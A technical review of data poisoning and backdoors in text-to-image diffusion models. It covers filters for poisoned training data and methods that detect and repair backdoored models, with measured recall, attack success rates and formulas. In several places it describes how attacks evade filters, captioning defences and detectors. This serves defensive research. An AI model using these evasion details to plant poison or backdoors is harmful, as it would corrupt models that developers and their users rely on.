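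Saved checkpoints limit the damage when prevention fails. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, also quoted by Mascellino, advises companies to back up model weights as carefully as databases. Work by Ding and colleagues offers some experimental support, because extra training on clean data only partly repaired a badly poisoned model. A backup is enough to recover from a deletion, but after hidden tampering the developer must also work out which checkpoints came before it, and going back several months can mean losing most of the work.

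Official guidance recommends most of these measures. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partner agencies, advises developers to treat outside models and weights as untrusted code, and to scan and isolate them. It also advises them to publish hashes or signatures of their own model files and be able to return to a known good version. The secure-development profile for generative AI (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that developers should protect weights and training data from unauthorised changes and analyse the data for signs of poisoning before using it. *AI Data Security* (2025), from CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, recommends signatures and records of where data came from, and warns about expired domains.

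These documents collect good practice but don't measure how many attacks each step prevents. Their advice on files, versions and access rests on well-understood mechanisms from ordinary software security. Their advice to look for poisoned data is hard to follow because it depends on detectors that can recognise carefully disguised examples.

### Attacks that leave no report

All the attacks described here were discovered because someone noticed stolen passwords, suspicious code, missing files or failing training runs. A successful backdoor causes none of these. If ten released image generators contained backdoors, and each backdoor independently had a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that none would be discovered is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

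Companies can also keep quiet about incidents they discover. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but made no public statement until October, after rumours had spread. The case might never have become public if nobody had posted about it. The scarcity of reported backdoors in image generators therefore does not establish whether hidden ones exist.

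## Tests of filters for training data

Developers who follow the official advice to look for poisoned data before training need a filter, which scores each image or image-caption pair and discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. Filters vary widely in how much poisoned data they catch, and most also discard many clean images.

### Recall, false positives and precision

Recall is the share of poisoned images that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it discards. Precision is the share of discarded images that are poisoned, and it depends heavily on how rare poisoned images are in the data.

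If 300 images in a dataset of 1 million are poisoned, a filter with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate would discard 0.47 × 300 = 141 poisoned images and 0.10 × 999,700 = 99,970 clean ones. Its precision would be 141/100,111, or 0.14%, so about one discarded image in 710 would be poisoned.

Shan and colleagues measured these rates for one filter on Nightshade images but reported its precision as 73%. The rates give that precision only if about 37% of the test images are poisoned. Precision measured on such a test set is of little use for predicting the filter's precision on a web dataset.

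A filter with low precision can still be useful. LAION discarded about 90% of its raw data for poor caption matches, so a developer with plenty of images may not mind losing another 10%. The 159 poisoned images that get through are the bigger problem. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with different numbers of miscaptioned images for each concept, and their results give an idea of how much poison a filter has to remove.

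| Poisoned images per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

Removing half of 100 poisoned images would lower the attack's success rate only from 89% to 82%, and removing three-quarters would still leave it at 58%. The training runs were small, at 12,500 pairs, so the counts don't carry over to a web dataset. But the results suggest that a filter with 47% recall helps little if the attacker has supplied more poisoned images than the attack needs.

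### Five defences against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested or considered five ways to keep their own poison out of a model.

| Defence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs with high training loss | 47% recall, and attack success fell by less than 5 points | Unusual clean pictures also have a high loss |
| Discard pairs whose caption doesn't match | 89% recall on mislabelled pictures, 47% on Nightshade | A Nightshade picture does match its caption |
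| Watch for jumps in a concept's frequency | No reliable signal | Frequencies also change for innocent reasons |
| Look for unusual gradients | Less than 32% recall | Most of the poison looks ordinary by this measure |
| Replace all captions with machine-written ones | Attack success fell by less than 6 points | The new captions are correct, but the pixel changes remain |

The loss filter relies on the network predicting noise poorly when an image and its caption don't match. It also discards some clean images, probably not at random. Wu and colleagues point out that these tend to be new or unusual material, which a developer needs most when updating a model.

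The gap between 89% and 47% for caption matching is to be expected with a clean-label attack, and Ding and colleagues later found this filter similarly weak against such poison.

Counting how often each concept appears might reveal poisoning in a small update. If a developer normally collects 100 dog pictures per batch and then gets 200, the change is easy to see. But in a dataset of 100 million images with 100,000 dog pictures, an attacker who adds 2,000 more raises the count by only 2%, and a popular film about a dog could easily cause the same increase.

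This defence looks for training examples whose gradients, the weight changes each example would cause, point in an unusual direction. It is more direct than the others, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the poisoned examples.

### Machine captioning as a defence and as a target

Machine captioning corrects false captions only if the captioning model describes each picture correctly, which the altered pictures of Wu and colleagues prevent.

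A survey of image generators suggests that an attacker could often study the captioning model in advance. Among developers who documented their captions from DALL-E 3 onwards, only OpenAI and Google used private captioning models, while the others used models that anyone can download.

Wu and colleagues then tried four filters on the miscaptioned pairs, each set to discard 5% of the clean data. A filter for image quality caught 6% of the poison, one for caption quality caught 1%, and one based on training loss caught 45%. A CLIP filter for caption mismatch caught all of it, because the captions don't match the pictures. But when the researchers prepared the pictures to evade that filter, it caught only 6%.

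Another defence tested was to clean the pictures before captioning, by compressing them as JPEGs, blurring them or adding random noise. The captioning model received the cleaned pictures, and the generator trained on the originals with the resulting captions. The table shows how often the captions were wrong and how often the poisoning then succeeded, for the basic attack and for one designed with such defences in mind.

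| Cleaning method | Wrong captions, basic | Poisoning success, basic | Wrong captions, prepared | Poisoning success, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

A clean model scores about 9% on this measure of poisoning, so compression and blur stopped the basic attack completely. Both take little compute, and a vandal with an off-the-shelf tool may not have prepared for them, so a developer may as well use them. They offer little protection against a skilled attacker who expects them.

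Purification with a diffusion model was much harder to get around. It reduced the rate of wrong captions under the prepared attack to 1.7%. It also damaged the clean pictures, lowering the average CLIP similarity between pictures and captions from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset then fell below 0.2, the usual threshold for keeping a pair. A generator trained on the resulting captions followed prompts poorly, and in one test it drew no birds when prompted for two birds on a rock.

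Purification is slow too. Cleaning 50,000 images took over 26 days on one Nvidia TITAN RTX graphics card. At that speed, cleaning 600 million images would take about ten months on 1,000 such cards. Wu and colleagues used a 2022 purification method with its original settings, so a newer method might be faster and do less damage.

Nvidia used several models to caption each training image for its SANA generator. Wu and colleagues imitated this setup with three models. When the software always kept the caption with the best CLIP score, the prepared attack produced wrong captions 99% of the time and the poisoning succeeded 84% of the time. Choosing more randomly among the three captions lowered these figures to 38% and 60%. Adding captioning models therefore helps only if the attacker can't predict which caption will be kept.

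### Commercial captioning services

The researchers attacked Microsoft's and Google's commercial captioning services with pictures designed to fool eight open image encoders at once. Microsoft's service gave the intended wrong caption for 42% of the pictures and Google's for 45%. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that had fooled each service. The poisoning succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The "over 73%" in the paper's abstract is the success rate of this poisoning, not the share of pictures that fooled the services.

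The same defences did little against these pictures. The caption-matching filter caught only 13% of them, and 77% still got wrong captions after JPEG compression. A service could look for customers who send many slightly different versions of one picture, but existing detectors are designed for attacks that make thousands of queries per picture, and this one needed about five.

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. That is defensible for a captioning service, since the attack doesn't breach its systems, but the attack harms customers who train a generator on the captions.

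### LightShed

The filters described so far look for general signs of poisoning, such as a high loss or a poor match between image and caption. *LightShed*, which researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio presented in August 2025, is instead trained to recognize the output of particular tools, such as Nightshade. Nightshade is free to download, so the researchers could run it on as many pictures as they liked and train LightShed on the results.

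According to its project page, LightShed works in three steps. It first detects whether a known tool has altered a picture, then estimates the alteration using what it has learned from poisoned examples, and finally removes the alteration to restore something close to the original.

LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. In the dataset with 300 poisoned images per million, it would catch nearly all of them. Precision is harder to predict, because finding no false positives in a test doesn't prove that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate were one clean image in 10,000, LightShed would flag about 100 clean images per million, and precision would be about 75%, still far better than 0.14%.

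The researchers also tested LightShed on other tools, including Glaze, an earlier program from the Chicago group that alters pictures so that a model can't learn an artist's style. A single LightShed model could recognise the work of several tools. This is a strong result for known tools, but it doesn't show that LightShed would recognise a tool its developers have never seen. Tools for artists have to be public to be useful, so anyone who wants to defeat one can generate as many examples as they like, whereas an attacker can keep a poisoning program private.

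Wu and colleagues plan to release Hemlock, a version of their captioning attack for visual artists, which they expect to further deter training on scraped pictures. Some of them helped make Nightshade and had warned early on that it probably wouldn't last. Hemlock's alterations target the captioning model rather than the generator, so LightShed would at least need new training examples, which will be easy to make once Hemlock is public.

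### Comparing pictures across a whole dataset

To catch unfamiliar poison, a filter has to detect some property that every attack must have. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small group of poisoned examples, even if each looks normal, can affect the model only if they all push it in the same direction. Their filter therefore looks for patterns across the dataset.

One of its six measures compares a picture's caption with the captions of similar pictures. A program finds the ten pictures closest to picture i, using a ready-made CLIP encoder, and calculates

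S_i = (1/10)·Σ_j sim(y_i, y_j)

where y_i is the picture's own caption, y_j is the caption of a neighbour, and sim is the similarity between the two. If eight neighbours have a similarity of 0.2 and two have 0.7, the score is 0.30. A low score means that the caption is out of place among pictures of this kind. Other measures include how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its neighbours better.

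TraceGuard combines the measures into five rankings and counts how many of them put an example in the top 10%. The count is 0.5 on average, since each ranking contributes 0.1. To decide how much to discard, the program first picks the share p of the dataset that gives the highest value of

p·(c − 2)

where c is the difference between the average count inside the selected group and the average count outside it. The numbers in this example are invented.

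| Share selected, p | Average count inside | Average count outside | Difference, c | p·(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.50 | 0.42 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 4.20 | 0.31 | 3.89 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 0.24 | 2.61 | 0.061 |

The program first selects the top 5% of scores for removal. If a shared phrase or a sharp drop in the scores identifies a better group, it discards that group instead. The developer doesn't have to know how much poisoned data there is.

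Li and colleagues tested the filter on 19 attacks against CLIP-type models and models that answer questions about pictures.

| Filter | Average recall | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC, which uses a vision-language model to check each pair | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIP caption matching | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

CLIP matching caught more than 93% of the poison in six attacks and at most 26% in the other 13, so its average represents neither group well. As in the Nightshade tests, it works when the caption is plainly wrong but fails if the image and caption look like a plausible pair.

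After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, although one of those attacks had hardly worked before filtering. High recall did not always stop an attack. The filter caught 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check, removing only the poison that the filter had caught left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison reduced it to 1.6%.

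TraceGuard also has serious weaknesses. It missed the poison from one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, and an outsider who posts pictures on the web would rarely manage to poison even 5% of the training data. When an attacker knew how TraceGuard worked, the filter's recall on another attack fell from 100% to 13%, though the attack then succeeded only 16% of the time. In a different test, the changes that hid the poison also ruined the attack, which gives some support to the idea that effective poison must leave traces.

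TraceGuard discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in unpoisoned datasets drawn from one source, and 20% in those drawn from several. Web data comes from many sources, so a developer filtering it would probably lose closer to 20%.

### Filtering at larger scale

Li and colleagues timed the scoring on up to about 600,000 examples and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. At that rate, scoring a web dataset of 600 million examples would take about 1,000 times as long, which would be feasible for a large company. It is less certain that detection would work at that size, and the tests included no diffusion models.

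Larger experiments have tested filters for content that developers can already recognise. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets of 100,000 to 8 million images, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe. They generated 10,000 images from each model and judged them with four automatic classifiers. Filtering out a given fraction of the unsafe images worked equally well at 1 million and 8 million images, and did not measurably reduce quality.

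The amount of unsafe output depended on the proportion of unsafe training images, not their number. This fits the view that an attacker who wants to change what a model generates for an ordinary word needs more poisoned images as the dataset grows, though the unsafe images, unlike poison, were not designed to have a large effect.

Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of the four classifiers had flagged, but 13.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe when the training images were synthetic, and 23.1% when they were real. A text encoder trained for safety lowered the 13.6% to 9.6%. A developer who filters the data can therefore still get unwanted behaviour from the rest of the system. Deliberately poisoned images would be harder to filter, since a classifier for unsafe pictures would not flag an altered photograph of a dog.

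### Who gains and who loses

A filter checks an image's pixels and caption, so it cannot detect why someone altered the image. An illustrator protecting a drawing and a vandal poisoning a photograph may use the same program, and LightShed would flag both images.

An artist who poisons pictures still benefits if the developer skips the flagged ones, but not if the developer cleans them and trains on them. In an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shawn Shan said that the Nightshade team had made bad data very hard to separate from good so that companies and artists would have a reason to work together. Companies that can reliably clean the pictures no longer have that reason.

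LightShed's developers say they want to help artists by exposing the weakness, and they share their code only on request and only for research. Glaze and Nightshade have a combined 8.8 million downloads, so many people may be relying on protection that no longer works. Hanna Foerster, one of the developers, told the University of Cambridge that "we must let creatives know that they are still at risk".

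Restricting LightShed's code may not help much. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reports that ordinary image-editing models, given a simple written instruction, removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes. The models outperformed specialised removal tools and left the pictures usable. A company that wants to ignore artists' wishes, or an individual who wants to copy one artist's style, therefore doesn't need LightShed.

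Filters do help users of open models, and small laboratories that have little money to spend on finding poison themselves.

Filters can also harm people who never altered a picture. At a false positive rate of 5%, a filter rejects about 50,000 clean images per million, and Li and colleagues warn that it may reject more from some sources than from others. The work of a photographer of rare subjects, or of a community whose captions are unusual for CLIP, could largely disappear from the data without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues add that a developer should not treat removal as proof that a contributor meant harm. If only 300 images in a million were poisoned, more than 99% of the images rejected would be clean, even at TraceGuard's average rates.

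## Tests of methods that find and repair backdoored models

Filtering training data doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Further training on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor. In *Elijah*, An, Chou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a BadDiffusion-backdoored model on a tenth of its clean training data. The trigger still produced the attacker's picture nearly every time, because clean data never contains the trigger.

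A defender first has to find some sign of the backdoor. For triggers in the starting noise, defenders usually reconstruct the trigger from the model's weights. For triggers in the prompt, most methods monitor the model while it generates a picture.

### Reconstructing a trigger in the starting noise

BadDiffusion works because the network adds a fixed multiple of the trigger to its output. With the standard schedule, that multiple is 1/(1+√0.98), or about 0.5, at the noisiest step. An and colleagues search for a pattern τ with the same property. A program adds τ to many draws of random noise ε, averages the network's outputs at the last step T, and adjusts τ to minimise

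‖mean of ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − 0.5·τ‖

The search needs no images and no guess about the attacker's target. The program then generates a batch of pictures from noise containing τ and measures how grainy they are and how much they differ from one another. A backdoored model tends to produce the same clear picture each time. A classifier trained on other clean and backdoored models then labels the model as clean or backdoored.

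An and colleagues tested the detector on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, and it was right at least 98% of the time for each attack. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) and *TERD* (Mo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which propose rival methods, later re-tested it.

| Test of the Elijah detector | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, accuracy | 100% | 98% | 100% |
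| Jiang and colleagues, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| Mo and colleagues, clean models passed | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Mo and colleagues, backdoored models caught | 52% | 100% | 62% |

When Mo and colleagues tested the detector on TrojDiff, it labelled every model as backdoored, including the clean ones. They had trained its classifier on only one combination of trigger and target. The detector's nearly perfect original results seem to depend on suitable training examples, which a defender facing an unknown attack may lack.

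Mo and colleagues also object to the fixed factor of 0.5. TrojDiff's network predicts only the random part of the noise, so for that attack the correct factor is 0. Their own method, TERD, removes the unknown factor by comparing two draws of noise. Take a trigger pixel of −1 and a factor of 0.43. For a random draw of 0.2, a BadDiffusion network should output 0.2 − 0.43 = −0.23, and for a draw of −0.5 it should output −0.93. Subtracting each draw from its output leaves −0.43 both times, so the two results match whatever the factor is. The program therefore looks for the pattern r that minimises

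‖[ε_θ(x_1, t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_2, t) − ε_2]‖ − w·‖r‖

where x_1 and x_2 are noisy inputs that contain r and the draws ε_1 and ε_2. The last term, with a small weight w, stops the search from returning an empty pattern. The first 3,000 rounds use only the noisiest steps, where the attacker's target hardly shows and random noise can stand in for it. Another 1,000 rounds refine the pattern with the picture that the model generates from it.

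For a clean model, the search ends with a pattern close to zero. TERD measures how far the reconstructed noise is from normal noise. For a pattern value r, this distance is r²/2 if the spread is unchanged. TERD uses both the average and the variance of the distance across the picture, because different patterns can have the same average. For example, the average is 0.031 both for a pattern of 0.25 everywhere and for a pattern of 1 on a sixteenth of the picture, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.015 for the second.

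TERD correctly classified all 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, as well as models trained on faces. Reconstructing the trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 chip, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train such a model. Once the trigger is known, checking one noise input takes about 0.003 seconds. In the BackdoorDM benchmark, Lin and colleagues independently confirmed the 100% rate for noise inputs on the same three attacks. They did not report a TERD result for the fainter, machine-designed trigger.

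### Checking the noise, and searching for repeated pictures

A defender can also check the input noise without examining the model. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares a histogram of the input values with one for normal random noise. Where TrojDiff's blended trigger is white, for example, the values have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6, instead of 0 and 1. DisDet flags an input if its distance from normal noise is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean inputs. This threshold lets through over 99.8% of clean noise, and it caught every trigger that Sui and colleagues tested from earlier attacks.

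The check takes little compute but is useful only to a service that accepts noise supplied by customers. It would not apply to a photograph submitted for restoration or editing, because the photograph's values don't follow a bell curve.

Jiang and colleagues' Diff-Cleanse instead searches for any noise pattern that makes a model's pictures alike. Clean models have such patterns too, but these usually produce a solid colour or meaningless noise. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises results whose entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are, is extremely high or low. Without this penalty, accuracy fell to between 51% and 75%. Diff-Cleanse flags a model if at least half of the generated pictures are near-copies of one another, as judged by an image encoder.

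On 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, this method was at least 97% accurate for every type of attack, without a classifier trained on known backdoors. Its reconstructed triggers also worked better than Elijah's. For VillanDiffusion, they produced the attacker's target in 83% to 100% of pictures, compared with at most 12% for Elijah's. A buyer would find seeing that target much more convincing than a score.

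### Repairing a model with a noise trigger

An and colleagues repair a model by training it to give the same output for noise containing the reconstructed trigger as a frozen copy of the model gives for that noise without the trigger. About 20 updates disable the real trigger, but a new trigger search can then find another pattern that still produces the target. They therefore also train the model normally, using either a tenth of the real data or the same number of images generated by the suspect model. The two options worked equally well. Attack success fell by 96% to 100%, while FID rose by 3% on average and 17% at most.

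Diff-Cleanse removes part of the network. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss by roughly

|θ·∂L/∂θ|

so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 has an importance of 0.01. The program adds up these scores for each channel, a group of weights that works as a unit, once for clean noise and once for triggered noise. It deletes the 1% to 2% of channels with the greatest difference and fine-tunes what is left. This reduced attack success by 78 to 100 percentage points and raised FID by about 3 to 4 points. Ordinary pruning, which removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures, had to delete 7% to 13% of them to achieve the same reduction, and raised FID by 4 to 8 points.

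Lin and colleagues got much less consistent results when they repaired four models with Elijah. A successful repair should make the triggered output look less like the attacker's picture, which raises the error between the two.

| Attack | Error before | Error after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 0.360 | 18.2 | 18.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 0.160 | 13.5 | 15.0 |
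| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 0.110 | 19.7 | 31.4 |
| Machine-designed faint trigger | 0.095 | 0.095 | 58.2 | 18.9 |

The repair clearly worked on BadDiffusion, but it damaged the TrojDiff model and changed the triggered output only slightly. With the faint trigger, ordinary images improved greatly but the triggered output did not change. A defender who judged this last repair by FID would wrongly conclude that it had worked very well.

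### Signs of a trigger in a prompt

T2IShield, which Zhongqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, examines the cross-attention map for each word in the prompt. In a normal picture of a dog on a sofa, the maps for "dog" and "sofa" have different shapes. If a trigger makes the model draw one fixed picture regardless of the other words, the maps for all the words look alike. T2IShield flags such prompts, finds the trigger word, and edits the model so that the word has the same effect as an empty prompt.

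Lin and colleagues saw this pattern in VillanDiffusion's prompt attack, which reproduces a fixed picture, but not in EvilEdit, which swaps one object for another. This makes sense, because when a model draws a cat instead of a dog, the word "sofa" in the prompt still determines where the sofa goes.

Zhai and colleagues, who had designed the BadT2I attack, proposed a detector called NaviT2I in 2025. It masks each word of a prompt in turn and measures how much the network's neuron activity changes in the first denoising step. An unusually large change suggests that the masked word is a trigger. The detector UFID makes small changes to the input and checks whether the resulting images stay suspiciously similar.

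*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared these detectors with its own on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. T2IShield has two versions, FTT and CDA.

| Detector | Fixed picture, VillanDiffusion | Patch, invisible character | Patch, trigger sentence | Object swap, EvilEdit | Personal subject, DreamBooth | Denoising steps needed |
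|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 64% | 52% | 50% | 51% | 53% | 50 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 72% | 51% | 51% | 49% | 59% | 50 |
| UFID | 92% | 51% | 59% | 54% | 67% | 200 |
| NaviT2I | 94% | 91% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 7 |
| Backdoor Sentinel | 96% | 94% | 91% | 74% | 75% | About 8 |

T2IShield did little better than guessing except on the fixed picture, which is consistent with the attention maps that Lin and colleagues examined. UFID has a similar weakness, because most of the picture still varies normally when the attacker changes only one object or a corner. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also notes this weakness and presents a detector that looks for parts of the picture that deviate from the prompt, without needing access to the model's internals. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) detects triggers by changing the strength of cross-attention, and argues that checking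 inputs during generation suits real services best. However, a check of this kind can't reveal a backdoor until somebody enters the trigger.

### Small changes to the prompt

A service can also try to break triggers without detecting them. In 2024, Chew and colleagues proposed altering each prompt slightly before the model receives it, by replacing words with synonyms, translating it into Spanish, changing lookalike characters back to Latin ones, or making random spelling changes. Lin and colleagues tested the synonym version on attacks that swap dogs for cats.

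| Attack | Success before | Success with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |
| Struppek and colleagues, text encoder | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |

The method changed accuracy on ordinary prompts by at most 0.22 percentage points, but it only helped when the trigger consisted of words. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't reliably remove the lookalike character in the encoder attack or the invisible one in BadT2I. Changing lookalike characters back to ordinary ones would probably have worked much better against the encoder attack. It is unclear why BadT2I's success rate doubled.

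VillanDiffusion's backdoor makes a model produce a fixed picture. Using synonyms against this attack raised the error between the output and that picture from 0.001 to 0.081, but worsened FID from 29 to 139. T2IShield's repair raised the error further, to 0.161, and worsened FID less, to about 65.

In the benchmark's other T2IShield results, the reported reductions equal the full starting values. They imply that attack success fell to zero for all five object-swap attacks, but also that accuracy on ordinary prompts fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. The repair may have made every model unusable, but a fault in the test is at least as likely. In either case, these results are not evidence that T2IShield removes the backdoors.

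### Backdoor Sentinel's measure of consistency

Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a model's noise predictions normally change gradually from one denoising step to the next. A trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target, and at some steps this makes the prediction jump. Their measure, temporal noise consistency, is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions for a prompt c:

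TNC_t(c) = mean of (ε̂_t(c) − ε̂_(t−1)(c))²

A high value means low consistency, despite the measure's name. If two neighbouring predictions for a three-pixel picture are (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.2, 0.3), the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and the measure is their mean, 0.017.

To learn what is normal, the auditor runs 500 clean prompts and records the average μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at each step. A prompt is suspicious if its value at any monitored step exceeds

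μ_t + k_t·σ_t

where k_t ranges from 2.5 at the most variable steps to 6 at the most stable ones. The limit can't be low everywhere, because the program makes about 30 comparisons per picture. If the values followed a bell curve and the steps were independent, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations throughout would wrongly flag about 17% of clean prompts.

The program monitors only the first 60% of generation, when the layout takes shape. BadT2I backdoors trained to act only in the remaining steps never worked. Most alarms come early, so detection takes about eight steps on average.

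The auditor needs the noise predictions the model makes while generating each picture, but not the model's weights. Ordinary customers never receive these predictions, so Wang and colleagues imagine a contract under which the company running the model supplies them. Some companies may refuse, because the predictions could help someone copy the model. The auditor also needs a separate baseline for each classifier-free guidance setting, because guidance changes the size of the predictions.

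The detector averaged 86% accuracy over the five attacks, compared with 75% for NaviT2I. If its error rate were the same for clean and triggered prompts, it would still wrongly flag about 14 of every 100 ordinary requests, which is a lot for a busy service. That makes it better suited to an audit, where a person can examine the flagged prompts, than to automatic blocking.

### A three-minute repair

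Backdoor Sentinel's repair starts from a single flagged prompt, and nobody has to work out which part of it is the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that each contain the original text unchanged. A clean reference model and the suspect model both draw a picture for each one. The program adds noise to the two pictures and trains the suspect model with the loss

L = ‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + 0.1·cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_sus))

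where x_ref is the noised reference picture and x_sus the noised picture from the suspect model. The first term teaches the model to denoise the normal picture even though the prompt contains the trigger. The second pushes its predictions for the two pictures apart, which disrupts the path to the attacker's target. Without the second term, attacks still succeeded 39% of the time on average.

The training covers only the part of generation where the detector found anomalies. It takes 50 updates and about three minutes on one A100 chip.

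| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID on clean prompts before | FID on clean prompts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, trigger sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 42.9 | 42.4 |

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the repair invalidates 98.5% of triggered samples. They get this figure by subtracting the 1.5% of attempts that still succeed from 100%, so it includes the roughly 15% that had failed before the repair. Even so, the repair cut the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%.

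FID for clean pictures worsened for three of the four attacks, but a large improvement in the DreamBooth model cancelled this out in the average. FID here measures distance from the reference model's pictures, and the repair trains on pictures from that model, so the scores may overstate the quality of the repaired models. In a separate test of three painting styles, the share of pictures showing the requested style fell by two or three percentage points.

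Limiting the repair to certain steps helps considerably. For the trigger sentence, training on all steps left an attack success rate of 42% after 50 updates. Getting below 1% took 200 updates and raised FID on clean prompts to 50.6. Two general methods for editing concepts out of a model did worse: one left an average success rate of 48%, and the other left 23% and more than doubled FID. Erasing the trigger is also a poor remedy for object swaps, because if "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, making the phrase meaningless doesn't make the model produce a dog again.

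The method needs a clean reference model, and a company that has one could simply use it. Wang and colleagues answer that the company may have trained its own model to do things the reference can't. This is a good reason, but the painting styles they tested are ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company's special training would survive the repair.

### Attacks and models outside the tests

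Sui and colleagues, among others, found that an attacker who knows how a defence works can sometimes get past it. When An and colleagues added their repair objective to the attacker's training, however, the backdoor failed to form. But designers mostly ran these tests on their own defences, and independent attackers would probably try more approaches.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues includes no triggers defined by meaning. This gap matters because the scene-based attack by Chen and colleagues evaded most prompt checks. Masking one word at a time is unlikely to expose a trigger spread over a whole scene. Temporal noise consistency might do better, because it doesn't depend on wording, but this is untested.

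These methods are also poorly suited to poisoning without a trigger. A model that has learned the wrong meaning of "dog" has no hidden pattern to reconstruct, and if some of the 500 clean prompts mention dogs, the faulty behaviour becomes part of the baseline. Backdoor Sentinel's repair might still help once a user has noticed the fault, since it needs only a bad prompt and a good reference model. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on Nightshade or similar poison.

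None of the tests covers a collection of LoRA files that users combine freely, although the sharing platforms' own checks missed the poisoned files in the PoisonLoRA experiment. Each combination is in effect a new model, and 20 LoRAs can form 190 pairs. Running 500 clean prompts through each pair would take 95,000 generations, even with every LoRA's strength fixed.

Evidence on models larger than Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes almost entirely from Wang and colleagues. On SDXL, their detector averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 69% for NaviT2I, and their repair reduced attack success to between 0% and 5.5%. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, so a company would be using images from an older model to repair a newer one.

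The tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium covered only the two patch attacks, and they measured changes in the latent because that model doesn't predict noise. Accuracy was 81%, down from 92% for the same attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, while NaviT2I's accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. The tests on this model did not include the repair. The evidence for the noise-trigger defences is even narrower, since nearly all of their tests used small models that generate images 28 to 256 pixels wide without a prompt.
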